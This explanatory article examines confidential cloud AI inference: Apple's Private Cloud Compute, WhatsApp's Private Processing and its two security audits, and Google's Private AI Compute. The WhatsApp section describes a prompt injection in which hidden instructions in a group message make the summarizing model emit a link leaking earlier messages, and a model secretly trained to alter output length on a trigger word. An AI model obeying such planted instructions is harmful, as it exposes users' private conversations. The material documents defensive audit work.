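Apple's 2024 announcement, *Private Cloud Compute*, sets five requirements for the service. One is stateless computation, which means that a PCC server, or node, uses a person's data only to answer the request and keeps none of it. The inference program deletes the data once it has replied, and the node regularly replaces the regions of memory that handled it, in case the program missed a copy. Anything written to the disk becomes unreadable at the next restart, because the Secure Enclave, a security processor that iPhones also contain, encrypts it with random keys that it changes at every reboot and never saves.

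Deletion after each reply still depends on the software working properly. As Dittmar and colleagues point out, no cryptographic protocol can force a server to forget a request it has decrypted.

Apple also requires enforceable guarantees, meaning that technical limits must protect the data even if company policy fails. In Apple's example, a load balancer, which distributes requests among servers, decrypts traffic and records thousands of requests while engineers troubleshoot it. PCC's load balancers never receive the decryption keys. On the node, only programs on a list signed by Apple can run, and nobody can add to the list while the node is running. Apple also avoided just-in-time compilation, in which a program generates new machine code as it runs, although machine-learning software often relies on it for speed. The security company Trail of Bits noted in *PCC*, written in the week of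 the announcement, that this technique has been a steady source of vulnerabilities.

The ban on privileged runtime access applies to Apple's own engineers. A node has no remote shell, debugging tools or developer mode, even for outages. It also has no general logging system, and only log fields that Apple defined and reviewed beforehand can leave it. Trail of Bits warned that a machine-learning team with so few measurements may not notice when users' requests drift away from the model's training data.

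Non-targetability means that an attacker cannot attack a chosen person without attacking the whole system. Apple assumes that a skilled attacker might get physical access to a node and break some of its hardware protections. To make this difficult, it takes high-resolution images of each server's components before sealing the case and arming a tamper switch, then inspects the server again at the data centre while an outside observer watches. Apple issues a certificate for the node's keys only after this inspection, and phones do not use nodes without one. If an attacker still compromises a node, PCC's routing is meant to keep them from choosing whose requests reach it.

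Verifiable transparency requires that outside researchers can inspect the software and confirm that the nodes run it. Apple meets this requirement by publishing the software and recording its measurements in a transparency log, which phones check before they send anything.

### One request from an iPhone

Before an iPhone can use PCC to summarize a long letter from a doctor, for example, it has to prove that it is authorized, without revealing whose phone it is. An identity service checks the device and gives it a long-lived token, which the phone exchanges at a second service for a batch of one-time tokens. The arrangement resembles Privacy Pass, an internet standard that separates issuing a token from using it (Davidson, *Privacy Pass Architecture*, 2024).

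Both services use blind signatures, which let them sign a token without seeing it. For example, suppose the signer's public numbers are 33 and 3, and its secret number is 7. The phone picks a token number, 31, and a random hiding number, 2. It computes 31 × 2³ = 248, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 17. The signer raises 17 to the power 7, divides by 33 and returns the remainder, 8. The secret power undoes the cube, so 8 is the hiding number times the signature on 31. The phone divides 8 by 2 to get the signature, 4. Anyone can check the signature with the public numbers, because 4³ = 64 leaves a remainder of 31 when divided by 33.

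When the phone later presents the pair (31, 4), the signer can verify the signature but cannot connect it to the 17 it signed, because the 17 could equally have come from token number 5 with hiding number 10 (5 × 10³ also leaves a remainder of 17). Real keys have hundreds of digits, so nobody can work out the secret number from the public ones.

The phone then requests nodes from the load balancer, revealing which model it needs but nothing about the user or the letter. The load balancer returns a small group of nodes that are probably free. The phone checks each node's certificate and attestation report and looks for the reported measurement in the transparency log.

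Logs of this kind usually store their entries in a Merkle tree. The operator hashes the entries in pairs, hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one hash remains, which it signs. To prove that a release is in a log of a million entries, the operator needs to send only 20 hashes, because 2²⁰ is just over a million. If the operator later removes or changes an entry, the top hash changes, and anyone who kept the old one can tell. An operator could still show different logs to different people, so outsiders need to compare copies. Apple provides a tool for checking the log's consistency.

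According to *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, Apple also records its advertised encryption keys in the log. Otherwise, a provider could give one user a unique key and use it to recognise that person's requests.

The phone encrypts the letter, then encrypts the key separately for each node that passed the checks. Suppose there are 10,000 nodes and the phone encrypts the key for 50 of them. If the load balancer spreads requests evenly, an attacker who controls one node and can intercept all the traffic can decrypt about one request in 200, and cannot choose whose requests those are. The request carries the one-time token outside the encrypted part and the long-lived token inside it.

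The phone sends the encrypted request through a relay run by another company, using a protocol called Oblivious HTTP. Cloudflare's *Privacy Gateway*, which describes a similar relay service, compares the request to a letter in an envelope, because the relay can read the address but not the contents. The relay passes the request on without the phone's IP address, so PCC can read the request but cannot see where it came from. This works as long as Apple and the relay company do not share what they know.

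At PCC, a gateway checks the one-time token. A node then decrypts the letter, checks the long-lived token, runs the model, returns the summary and deletes the letter. The letter still contains the patient's name while the node processes it. Trail of Bits pointed out that PCC can remove identifying details only from the metadata, so an attacker inside a node would often learn from a request's text who it was about.

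### How the tokens held up in tests

Dittmar and colleagues tested these rules on the live service from December 2025 to early March 2026 by editing the tokens stored on a Mac. A one-time token worked for two to five requests before PCC rejected it. Tokens copied from another Mac also worked, even when the one-time tokens did not belong to the long-lived token. Apple's documentation says that PCC checks this. Nodes also accepted long-lived tokens with the signature erased. Apple's published source code contains a signature check, but the service did not seem to use it.

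These faults weaken Apple's control over who uses the service more than they weaken privacy, and none of them let the researchers read another person's request. One finding does affect privacy, because each one-time token carries an extra random value that ties it to the long-lived token, and a node that receives both can link requests from the same device. The node cannot identify the device's owner, and Apple gives the complete set of values only to the node that handles the request.

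### What outsiders can inspect

Apple promised to publish the software image of every production build within 90 days of adding it to the log. New software can therefore handle requests for up to 90 days before outsiders can study it, but its measurement is already public, so Apple cannot swap in a different program without detection.

Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes the tools for studying these images. The Virtual Research Environment runs node software in a virtual machine on a Mac with at least 16 GB of memory. Researchers can start any release, send requests to demonstration models, and change or debug the code. Apple has also released source code for several components, including the program on the user's device that checks attestation and another that filters a node's logs.

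Apple pays up to $1 million for a remote attack that runs arbitrary code on a PCC node with whatever permissions the attacker wants. It pays up to $250,000 for extracting a user's request data from PCC remotely, $150,000 for extracting it from a privileged position on the network, and $100,000 for running code that attestation does not cover.

Drinor Selmanaj, founder of the security company Sentry, used the research environment to find a serious flaw. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a bug in the program that sets up a node as it starts. An attacker who supplied the node's configuration could write files with full administrator rights and send the node's telemetry, including data about inference, to an outside server. Apple paid $150,000 for the report (Amir, 2026, *Apple Pays Sentry Founder $150,000 for Private Cloud Compute Vulnerability*). Checking the software against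 the log would not have revealed the flaw, because it was in Apple's own code, but an outsider was able to find it because Apple had published that code.

### Trail of Bits' objections, two years on

Trail of Bits praised the design but doubted that Apple, a secretive company, would release enough code for a proper review. Apple has since published images, source code and a research environment, which partly address this concern. But Dittmar and colleagues note that Apple's builds are not reproducible, so nobody can confirm that the programs on the nodes were built from the published source code. The programs also lack symbols, the function names that make machine code easier to follow. Reviewers have to work backwards from the machine code, which is slow and which few people can do.

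Trail of Bits also objected that attestation gives users limited assurance when Apple effectively owns the attestation keys. Apple has since commissioned an outside auditor to examine how it prepares and certifies nodes, according to its security certifications page. An audit can catch careless procedures, but Apple could still deliberately certify a false node. This adds little risk for most users, because they already rely on Apple's software to keep the data on their iPhones private. It matters more to an organisation that wants protection from Apple itself.

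The GPU was another concern. Earlier in 2024, Trail of Bits had found LeftoverLocals, a flaw that let one program on a shared GPU read another's language-model output from uncleared memory. It affected Apple's M2 processors but not Nvidia's. Non-targetability makes such an attack less useful on PCC, because the attacker cannot choose to share a node with a particular victim. Trail of Bits agreed but still expected other flaws in Apple's GPUs, which had received less scrutiny in AI work than Nvidia's.

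Trail of Bits wanted to know which log fields could leave a node. Apple has since released the source code of the filter that decides this. Trail of Bits also doubted Apple's claim that statistical audits would expose a load balancer that steered requests, since an attacker who controlled the balancer and a node could fake the statistics. The source code projects that Apple named do not include the load balancer, so this objection still stands.

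Their biggest question was whether Apple would ever train models on PCC. Training leaves traces of the data in a model's weights, which would break Apple's promise not to keep user data. Apple has promised to use the data only to answer the request, but attestation alone cannot prove that it does so. *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox* (Husain and Nguyen, 2026) demonstrates why, using Apple Reference Image, a scheme for proving that a photograph came from a real iPhone camera, in which PCC decrypts and develops the raw picture.

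Husain and Nguyen simulated two servers that processed 27 photographs, returned identical images and passed the same attestation and log checks. One server also kept a gradient, the set of numbers that a training program uses to adjust a model's weights. The gradient took up only about 48 KB, but the researchers used it to rebuild the 64-by-64-pixel input almost exactly.

Recovering an input from a gradient can be as simple as division. Suppose a neuron in the first layer has inputs of 0.2 and 0.8 and an error signal of 0.5. The gradients for its weights are the error times each input, or 0.1 and 0.4. The gradient for its bias, a constant that the neuron adds to its sum, is the error, 0.5. Dividing the weight gradients by the bias gradient gives back the inputs, 0.2 and 0.8.

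The simulation did not involve Apple's servers, and it assumed that the log's operator had approved the dishonest program. On the real service, Apple would have to publish that program, and a researcher could find the extra code. The assurance against secret training therefore depends on researchers reading new releases carefully, and they may get a release up to three months after it enters service.

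### The move to Google Cloud

Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* (8 June 2026) explains that Apple built its newest models with the technology behind Google's Gemini. Apple runs the most demanding tasks, such as complex reasoning and agents that use tools, on Nvidia GPUs in Google Cloud, and still runs Private Cloud Compute on its own servers. InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* (2026) quotes Jonathan Sandhu, a systems architect, who sees the privacy design as a way around a business dependency on Google's models.

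| | On Apple's chips | On Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Apple processors | Intel processors with TDX, Nvidia Blackwell GPUs, Google's Titan chip |
| Data centres | Under Apple's control | Google's |
| Approves the software | Apple | Apple |
| Holds the decryption keys | Secure Enclave | A separate confidential virtual machine |
| Record of the hardware | Images of the parts and a certificate for each node | Append-only ledger of every machine |
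| Root of trust for attestation | Apple | At least two independent vendors for sensitive components |

Alongside TDX and Nvidia's confidential mode, Titan checks that the server started with untampered firmware. Apple keeps the ledger to defend against supply-chain attacks. If phones or Apple's own systems check each attestation against the ledger, an attacker who extracted a key from an Intel chip bought elsewhere could not use that key to pose as a PCC node. Apple's post does not explain exactly how this check works.

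Two independent roots of trust protect against a stolen or forged attestation key. Apple requires them for any component that could leak user data if someone compromised it. If an attacker had a 1 in 100 chance of breaking each vendor's attestation, and the two were independent, the chance of breaking both would be 1 in 10,000.

Protecting the data itself requires every part to work, so the same arithmetic does not apply. If Intel's isolation, Nvidia's firewall and Google's boot checks each had a 1 in 100 chance of a serious flaw, the chance of at least one flaw would be about 3 in 100. Husain and Nguyen point out that the move to Google adds vendors, firmware and supply chains that users have to trust. Apple's two-vendor rule makes it harder to lie about which software is running, but users still depend on more companies than they did when Apple made everything.

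Apple also divides the work inside each server. It keeps the keys that the phone encrypts to in a separate confidential virtual machine that accepts no outside input. The inference program is the most likely place for an attacker to break in because it has to read whatever users send, but an attacker who did so would not find the keys there. A separate process first parses each request's network data, so a malformed request is less likely to affect other users.

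The inference software serves many users, and Apple restarts it after a short time but doesn't give the interval. Restarting limits how long an intruder can stay and how much old text builds up in memory. Old text did build up in Ibrahim and colleagues' test of llama.cpp.

### Why Apple does not rely on confidential computing alone

Apple includes the host system in the trusted computing base, although confidential computing normally leaves it out. On Google Cloud, the firmware, the host and guest operating systems, and the application must all meet PCC's rules on public inspection and administrator access.

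Apple does this because someone with privileged access outside the virtual machine can attack it through side channels, as in the TDXRay attack. If the host runs only published software and offers no administrator login, an insider has nowhere to run such an attack. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) write in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* that Apple and Google developed a host stack for this purpose and made it open source so that outsiders can inspect it.

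The drawback is more code to inspect. But a bug in the host alone does not expose the data, because the attacker still has to get past TDX and the GPU's protections. The extra rules give less protection against someone who attaches a probe to the server's memory, as the TEE.fail attackers did. In that case, users depend on Google's physical security and on the relay, which keeps the attacker from knowing whose requests the machine will receive.

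InfoQ also reports that Sandhu asked what would happen if a government ordered Google to hand over data. If the protections work, Google has only ciphertext and cannot pick out one person's requests. The government would therefore have to make Google attack its own machines, which would probably expose the requests of many strangers instead of a particular suspect's. Apple has contested such orders in court, and Sandhu doubts that Google would do the same.

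### How far the rollout has got

Apple said in June that it would add the new system's protections gradually during a summer preview, and MacRumors' *Apple's Private AI Will Run on Google's Servers* (2026) described the system as not fully implemented. Nvidia announced that its GPUs were already handling PCC inference.

By early July, some users could send data to Google Cloud after accepting a permission prompt, which 9to5Mac (2026) found in Apple's office apps on iOS 26 and in the test version of iOS 27. If the new PCC handled these requests, as 9to5Mac's account suggests, people were using it while Apple was still adding protections. Apple had not disclosed which Google Cloud regions it was using. Developers have asked on Apple's forum, in *Private Cloud Compute trust model across multiple cloud vendors*, how to find out where PCC processed a request and whether they can keep requests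 in one region.

Later in June, Apple's security chief, Ivan Krstić, presented a scale of four levels for cloud AI at the Confidential Computing Summit, according to Converge Digest's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute Beyond Apple Data Centers* (2026):

| Level | What it requires |
|---|---|
| 0 | Ordinary cloud AI, protected mainly by policy |
| 1 | Sealed, auditable inference servers with measured start-up and tamper-resistant logs |
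| 2 | Also public transparency, anonymous sign-in and non-targetability |
| 3 | Also defences against advanced side channels and supply-chain attacks, with less trust in the cloud company |

The scale separates services that only run in protected hardware from those that also hide the user's identity, a difference that marketing often obscures. But Apple wrote the scale, and its top level closely matches what Apple built. No outside body has rated PCC on it.

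Apple also promised to add the Google Cloud version to its PCC Security Guide later in 2026. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' published policies, dates a large revision of the guide to 7 July in its *Change record* (2026). The new contents list, which ConductAtlas reproduces, has no chapter on Google Cloud. It does have a chapter on an agent that carries limited information from one request to the next over a single connection, which stretches the original idea of stateless computation. A small change followed on 14 August, and ConductAtlas' *Apple Private Cloud Compute Security Guide* page listed no further changes as of 21 October.

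In November, Husain and Nguyen still based their description of the Google Cloud version on the June announcement. Apple has said it will publish all the binaries for that version and let researchers in its bounty programme work on live nodes in a research mode. Until it does both, outside checks of PCC mainly cover the version that runs on Apple's own chips.

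## WhatsApp's Private Processing and what two audits found

WhatsApp encrypts messages end to end. Only the phones in a conversation hold the keys, so Meta, which owns WhatsApp, can deliver the messages but not read them. A feature that summarizes a group's unread messages conflicts with this, because a language model on Meta's servers has to read the text. Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues (2025), in *Security and Privacy Assessment*, found that Meta used the version of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights. At two bytes each, the weights fill 16 GB, more memory than most phones have.

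Meta announced Private Processing in April 2025 as a way for its servers to do this work without anyone at the company seeing the messages. It is optional, and the user taps a button for each summary. The phone then sends the text of the chosen messages, oldest first, with each sender's display name. Android phones also send the captions of pictures and videos, but not the pictures themselves. WhatsApp's AI writing assistant runs on the same system, according to heise online's *Writing Help*.

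The messages also include what other people in the group wrote, although those people did not press the button. For sensitive chats, Meta offers a setting called Advanced Chat Privacy that is meant to keep messages out of AI features.

### How the design differs from Apple's

Meta had nearly the same goals as Apple and used several of the same parts. Requests go through an outside relay run by the network company Fastly, and anonymous credentials limit how many requests each phone can make. Meta uses AMD processors with SEV-SNP and Nvidia H100 GPUs in confidential mode, while Apple started with its own chips.

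Three confidential virtual machines handle each request. The orchestrator receives the messages and passes them to a second machine, which runs the summarizing model. The orchestrator then sends the summary to a third, where another model checks that it meets Meta's standards. WhatsApp verifies only the orchestrator, which verifies the other two machines on the phone's behalf, whereas an iPhone verifies every Apple node that could decrypt its request.

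Meta also built attestation into the connection, using a variant of TLS called RA-TLS. The orchestrator puts its attestation report, which contains a hash of its public key, inside the certificate it presents to each phone. Unlike an ordinary TLS certificate, which ties a key to a name such as a web address, this one ties the key to a type of chip and a particular program, but it does not show who owns the machine.

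The phone makes the usual attestation checks before it sends any messages. Meta submits its measurements to Cloudflare, which signs and publishes them, whereas Apple runs its own transparency log.

### Two audits before launch

Meta paid two security companies to examine the system, and both reports came out in August 2025. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) describes the work of six consultants from Trail of Bits. In February 2025 they spent two engineer-weeks on the design, six on the infrastructure and four on the code. They could read all the source code and test the running machines.

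Their threat model centred on a Meta employee with physical access to the servers who keeps attacking over a long period. It also included engineers who slip malicious code into Meta's software or deploy a malicious virtual machine. It left out collusion between Meta and Fastly or Cloudflare, a dishonest chip maker, and attacks that tamper with the electronics of servers in Meta's data centres. Because that last exclusion covers only servers in the data centres, an insider could still buy the same kind of AMD processor, extract its key at home and bring the key to work. Several of the findings depend on this.

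Bakos Lang and colleagues at the other company, NCC Group, spent 115 person-days on their review, nearly twice as long. They mostly read source code but also tested some of Meta's development systems.

| | Trail of Bits | NCC Group |
|---|---|---|
| High | 8 | 0 |
| Medium | 4 | 3 |
| Low | 4 | 14 |
| Informational | 12 | 4 |
| Total | 28 | 21 |

heise online adds these up to 49 vulnerabilities, but at least seven problems appear in both reports, so the two teams found at most 42 different ones. Many of the informational entries are suggestions, not weaknesses that someone could exploit.

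The severity ratings differ partly because the auditors use different scales. Trail of Bits separately rates how serious a flaw is and how hard it is to exploit, while NCC Group combines the two into a single risk rating. For example, both found that WhatsApp did not properly check the firmware's patch level, and both judged the consequences serious and the attack difficult. Trail of Bits therefore rated the flaw high severity and high difficulty, while NCC Group rated it low risk.

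### Four high-severity flaws

WhatsApp's attestation left out the client's random number, which normally proves that a report is new, so a server could present the same report to any number of phones.

If an insider broke into one of these virtual machines once and copied its private key, an ordinary server holding the key and the matching certificate would pass all the phone's checks. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* describes this as a single success becoming a permanent backdoor. Hess and colleagues note that some side-channel attacks need millions of signatures, which an attacker can collect much more easily on a machine in a private laboratory than on a server in use. The certificates also lasted too long. Bakos Lang and colleagues found that the virtual machine replaced its key every five minutes, but each certificate was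 valid for a year.

The hardware now signs a random number that the phone sends at the start of each connection, so a stolen report no longer works. Meta also cut the certificates' validity to ten minutes.

Bakos Lang and colleagues point out that the phone also encrypts each request to a gateway that Meta runs, so an attacker with a fake server would need access to Meta's network too. Trail of Bits therefore overstates the danger from outsiders when it writes that the attacker could have run the fake server anywhere in the world. An insider, the attacker that both audits worried about most, may already have that access.

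The patch-level check was flawed because it read the level from the wrong place. AMD regularly fixes security bugs in its chips' firmware, and WhatsApp refuses to connect to a chip whose firmware is too far out of date. Each chip derives its signing key from a built-in secret and its firmware versions. Firmware can derive the keys for its own patch level and lower ones, but not for higher ones. For each key, AMD issues a certificate that lists the key's patch level.

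WhatsApp took the patch level from the attestation report, where the chip's firmware fills in the number. Suppose the app requires level 8 and an attacker has a chip at level 1, with a known bug that gives control of the firmware. The attacker makes the firmware write 8 in the report and sign it with the key for level 1. The signature is valid and 8 meets the minimum, so the app would have accepted the chip. The app now also reads AMD's certificate, which lists level 1, and rejects any report with a different patch level.

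This fix does not stop every attack on older chips. Researchers have extracted keys from two earlier generations of AMD server processors by briefly disturbing the voltage, and on the newer of the two, the attack also reveals the keys for future patch levels. Hess and colleagues therefore advised Meta to use only the generation after those, for which nobody had yet published such an attack.

In the other two cases, the virtual machine's measurement omitted something that affected the machine. Each machine needs a few settings that vary by server, such as network addresses. The host supplied these in a file that the machine read after the chip had measured the software. An insider who controlled the host could add a setting that made the system load extra code as it started. This code could copy every message from inside the protected machine, and the attestation would still be valid.

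Meta could not easily include these settings in the measurement because they change often and describe its internal network. The virtual machine now treats them as potentially hostile and accepts only settings on a fixed list, with values of up to 50 letters, digits, underscores, dashes and dots.

The host also supplies ACPI tables, which describe a computer's hardware to the operating system at startup. These tables can contain small programs that set up devices. A malicious host could describe a fake device whose program reads or changes the virtual machine's memory, including messages and encryption keys. Hess and colleagues confirmed on a test machine that a table could write to memory. Meta replaced the program that starts the virtual machine with one that verifies the tables, so tampering with them now changes the measurement and the phone refuses to connect.

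### Genuine attestation and correct verification

The flaws in freshness and patch level helped only an attacker who had already broken a chip or a virtual machine, and Hess and colleagues rated them highly difficult to exploit. They rated the unmeasured settings and tables moderately difficult. An attacker needed only control of the host to exploit these, and confidential computing exists to keep out whoever controls the host.

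With the settings and the tables, the AMD chip worked as AMD had specified. It measured the software loaded at launch and signed an accurate report. The mistake was to conclude from this report that nothing else could change what the machine did. An attestation is genuine if a real chip produced it. Verification is correct only if the client also establishes everything else that its security depends on. The audits show how many separate questions that involves:

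| What the client needs to know | What the software did when reviewed | Hess and colleagues | Bakos Lang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the report for this connection? | Accepted the same report repeatedly | High | Not listed |
| Is the patch level real? | Relied on the number in the report | High | Low |
| Can unmeasured settings change the program? | Loaded them without strict checks | High | Low |
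| Can hardware tables change the program? | Loaded them without measuring them | High | Not listed |
| Has Cloudflare signed the measurement? | Checked the signature only if the server sent one | Not listed | Low |
| Is the signature for the right kind of program? | Ignored the category | High | Low |
| Is the approved version still safe to use? | Ignored the date | Informational | Medium |
| Does the chip belong to Meta? | Did not check | High | Low |
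| Is the GPU genuine and in confidential mode? | Did not check its attestation | High | Not listed |

The category matters because Cloudflare also kept unmonitored logs for Meta's test software. An insider could have added a malicious program to a test log, and WhatsApp would have accepted it as approved. The date matters because an insider could have gone back to an old, approved version with a known bug.

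In two cases, the software continued after a check was skipped or failed. If the server sent no Cloudflare signature, WhatsApp skipped that check and continued, although a comment in the code already marked this behavior for change. Hess and colleagues also altered a file that a virtual machine loads, so that it no longer matched its approved hash. The checking program reported an error, but the main service started anyway.

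Meta fixed both. Trail of Bits says developers would have found many of the problems through negative testing, which means deliberately supplying bad input and confirming that the system rejects it. Ordinary tests would have missed them because the system worked with valid input.

### What Meta fixed and what it left

Meta resolved 16 of the 28 issues in Trail of Bits' report, partly resolved four and left eight open. It fixed 16 of NCC Group's 21 findings, accepted the risk in four and had yet to fix one. It fixed every medium-rated finding. However, two of the eight high-severity issues are only partly resolved, so Trail of Bits somewhat overstated the fixes when it wrote in its article that Meta had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting WhatsApp's privacy model.

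One of the two is about whose chip the phone is connected to. AMD sells millions of processors a year, and WhatsApp accepted a report from any sufficiently up-to-date one. Keys that researchers extracted from other AMD chips are freely available online. AMD still issues seven-year certificates for those chips and cannot revoke an individual chip's certificate. Locks and cameras in Meta's data centres do not prevent an attack that uses a key taken from a chip elsewhere.

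Meta now publishes the identities of its authorized servers in an external log and considers this sufficient protection. Auditors can use the log to look for chips that should not be there. But Meta says that only a future version will provide cryptographic proof of a server's identity and fully resolve the issue. This suggests that phones do not yet reject unlisted chips themselves. Apple's phones already refuse any node without a certificate from Apple.

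The other partly resolved issue is that Meta's builds, like Apple's, are not reproducible. At the time of the review, an engineer had compiled one component by hand and put it in internal storage, where a single developer could have replaced it without anyone noticing. Meta now builds its software automatically and records where each part came from. This makes tampering by one employee much harder, but outsiders still have to examine the finished programs.

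Several of the fixes protect users' anonymity. Phones used to get the gateway's encryption key from Meta, which could have tracked people by giving them unique keys. Phones now get the key from Fastly and check it against a signature key built into the app. Meta's credential service could also have marked someone by issuing a faulty token, so it must now prove that each token is correct.

Bakos Lang and colleagues found another leak that no trusted hardware could have prevented. Someone who joins a WhatsApp group cannot see earlier messages, but could post a message with hidden instructions for the model. The next member to request a summary might then get a link whose address contained parts of the earlier conversation, and clicking it would send those parts to the newcomer. WhatsApp no longer turns addresses in summaries into clickable links.

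Meta left the length of the encrypted responses visible. If someone secretly trained a model to write much longer summaries whenever a certain word appeared, anyone watching the network could tell which requests contained that word. Padding every message to one of a few standard sizes would hide most of the differences in length, and Bakos Lang and colleagues recommended a method that adds about 12% on average. Meta judged the leak too small to justify the work.

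Some of the other open issues concern identifying users. Meta handles traffic at about 100 locations worldwide, so an insider could narrow a target down to a region, then match when a phone fetched a credential with when someone used one. Meta says this matching will be difficult once many people use the service, and plans to change how phones fetch credentials. The tokenizer may also leak text through its pattern of memory access, the type of weakness that the TDXRay attack exploited on Intel's chips. Trail of Bits listed the tokenizer issue as informational, and Meta has not fixed it.

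### What the audits could not show

Neither team found any sign that Meta could read messages in normal operation or that the servers kept them afterwards. These conclusions apply to the software as it was in the first half of 2025, while Meta was still changing it. Bakos Lang and colleagues warn that the launched version may differ from the one they examined. During their review, Meta replaced its inference software with vLLM. Trail of Bits had not comprehensively examined the inference software either. Bugs in such software can be serious. For example, an attacker broke into NEAR AI's protected servers partly through SGLang, which is similar software.

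The audits also did not cover Fastly's relay, Cloudflare's signing service, or the firmware from AMD and Nvidia, all of which the design depends on. If Fastly and Meta pooled their records, they could identify users. Bakos Lang and colleagues note that Fastly and Cloudflare have contracts with Meta, not with WhatsApp's users, so the main deterrent to collusion is the damage to their reputations if it were discovered.

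The two reports describe Cloudflare's role differently. Hess and colleagues write that Meta has to register approved software in a public, append-only ledger. Bakos Lang and colleagues found no Merkle tree, which such logs normally use, only measurements that Cloudflare signs and publishes. Their description of what a phone checks is more precise. The phone checks a signature, which shows that Cloudflare approved the measurement but not that everyone else can see the same entry. Trail of Bits lists this reliance on one company's honesty as an open issue.

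An audit also cannot extend the protection that the chip offers. SEV-SNP encrypts memory, but it relies on a permissions table to prevent tampering. That table has no cryptographic protection because the design assumes that nobody can write to the memory chips directly. An insider with the right equipment and enough time beside the server could do so. Hess and colleagues recommended sealed enclosures that cut the power if someone opens them, with outsiders checking the seals, but neither report includes confirmation that Meta has installed them.

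Users also have to trust the WhatsApp app, because Meta writes it and it carries out all the checks. Its source code is not public. Meta points out that anyone can download and analyse the app, but Bakos Lang and colleagues say this would take considerable work. Researchers can see the virtual machine images, but only reviewers who sign confidentiality agreements can see the model weights and prompts.

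Each audit missed problems that the other found. Only Trail of Bits reported the problem with the hardware tables, and only NCC Group noticed that WhatsApp accepted servers with no Cloudflare signature. Both teams examined the unmeasured settings file, but NCC Group described only the risk of altered network addresses, while Trail of Bits found that an attacker could use the file to run code.

The overlap between the two audits gives a rough idea of how many problems neither team found. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second. The audits found 28 and 21 problems, with seven in common, so the same method gives an estimate of 28 × 21 / 7 = 84 problems in total, twice the 42 that the teams found. The method assumes that the two searches were independent and that every problem was equally easy to find. Neither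 assumption holds here, and many of the remaining problems would be minor, so the estimate is only a reason to expect that a third audit would find more.

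## Protected inference on TPUs in Google's Private AI Compute

Google's Private AI Compute is similar to Meta's Private Processing, but it runs mostly on Google's own hardware rather than on protected chips bought from AMD and Nvidia. Its Gemini models run on Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), chips that Google designs for neural networks. Google also writes the scheduling software and makes the Pixel phones that use the service. In *Private AI Compute*, Yagnik (2025) announced the service that November as "one integrated Google tech stack" and promised that nobody but the user could access the data, "not even Google".

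The first features to use Private AI Compute were Magic Cue, which offers suggestions on Pixel 10 phones, and transcript summaries in the Recorder app. In June 2026 Google let the Pixel Screenshots app, which had worked entirely on the phone, also process images in the cloud. This processing is highly likely to run on Private AI Compute too, according to Android Authority's *Pixel Screenshots just moved away from using on-device AI only*, though Google mentioned only a "secure, isolated environment".

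### CPU nodes and TPU nodes

A front-end server receives the request from the phone, and a pipeline server chooses a TPU machine, which runs Gemini. A safety server then checks the answer for policy violations and copyrighted text before it is returned to the phone. Google calls the protected machines trusted nodes, and it protects the CPU and TPU nodes in different ways.

The front-end, pipeline and safety servers run on CPUs, in confidential virtual machines based on AMD SEV-SNP. According to Google Cloud's *Remote attestation overview*, AMD's security processor signs the report on the machine's initial state with a key stored in the chip. The evidence therefore comes from AMD rather than from Google, which operates the server.

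For the TPU nodes, Google built what it calls a hardened TPU platform, starting with Trillium, its sixth-generation TPU. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025), the technical brief for the launch, describes the platform's properties as "comparable to a typical TEE". A Titan security chip anchors a chain of checks from the first modifiable code up to the operating system. If the machine passes, Google gives it a secret key that it needs to take part in the service. Nobody can open a command line or run arbitrary programs on a running node, even in an emergency. Google also isolates workloads in virtual machines and uses an IOMMU, a hardware unit that restricts which memory attached devices can access. The brief lists memory encryption among the system's overall defences but does not specify whether it covers the TPU's own memory.

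The hardened platform may well be as strong as a TEE against an ordinary administrator, since there is no way to log in. SEV-SNP is meant to protect a virtual machine even when the host is malicious, whereas the protections that Google lists for TPU nodes depend more on the host running the right software. That software is therefore part of the trusted computing base. Apple made a similar choice on its own chips. No other manufacturer vouches for a TPU node, because Google makes the Titan chip, installs its keys at the factory and operates the service that checks them.

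### How the nodes admit one another

The checks between machines all ultimately depend on Borg Prime, the central program that assigns work across Google's network. According to *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025), the public report of a review by NCC Group, the phone's software contains a public key for the front-end server. The matching private key stays in Keystore, an internal Google service that uses keys on behalf of other programs, and never reaches the server.

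When a front-end server starts, it sends its attestation report to Borg Prime. If the report shows the expected program on a genuine chip, Borg Prime issues a signed token with an expiration time. The server presents the token to Keystore, which performs the decryption steps the server needs to communicate with phones. If someone has altered the program, its measurement doesn't match the expected one, so Borg Prime issues no token and Keystore doesn't perform those steps.

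The other servers follow a similar procedure without Keystore. Each generates a key pair at startup and gets a token from Borg Prime that ties its public key to a genuine node running a particular program. When two servers connect over ALTS, Google's internal counterpart to TLS, each checks the other's token. Because the tokens expire, the servers need to agree on the time. Google runs a cryptographically protected clock service to stop an attacker from reusing an expired token by turning back a server's clock.

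The front end also checks the phone's state and whether the app is genuine, using certificates that the manufacturer built into the phone.

In this account, the phone relies on Keystore to query Borg Prime and on Borg Prime to check AMD's signature, whereas WhatsApp checks the signature itself. Even for the CPU nodes, which have an independent root of trust, the user must therefore rely on Google's verification.

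### What NCC Group reviewed

Google hired NCC Group, which had also audited WhatsApp's system, in the spring of 2025. Ten consultants spent 100 person-days on the work:

| Stage | Person-days | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| April to May | 21 | Design of the whole system |
| June to September | 20 | The encrypted session between phone and front end, and the links between servers |
| June to September | 44 | Front-end code, address-hiding relay, transparency log, crash reports, outgoing connections |
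| Afterwards | 15 | The public report |

The review left out AMD's confidential computing platform, the phone apps and the ALTS code. It covered the hardened TPU platform, the newest part of the system, only in the design stage. The detailed stages covered the model server's crash settings and its connections to other machines, but not the security of the TPU hardware. The platform received some share of 21 person-days, and no hands-on testing of it was reported.

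The consultants made eleven findings, none of them high or critical:

| Finding | Risk | What it threatens |
|---|---|---|
| No limit on queued session messages | Medium | Availability |
| No limit on attestation data | Medium | Availability |
| Timing can unmask users | Medium | Anonymity |
| Wrong documentation and possible unexpected behaviour in some functions | Low | Reliability of the session code |
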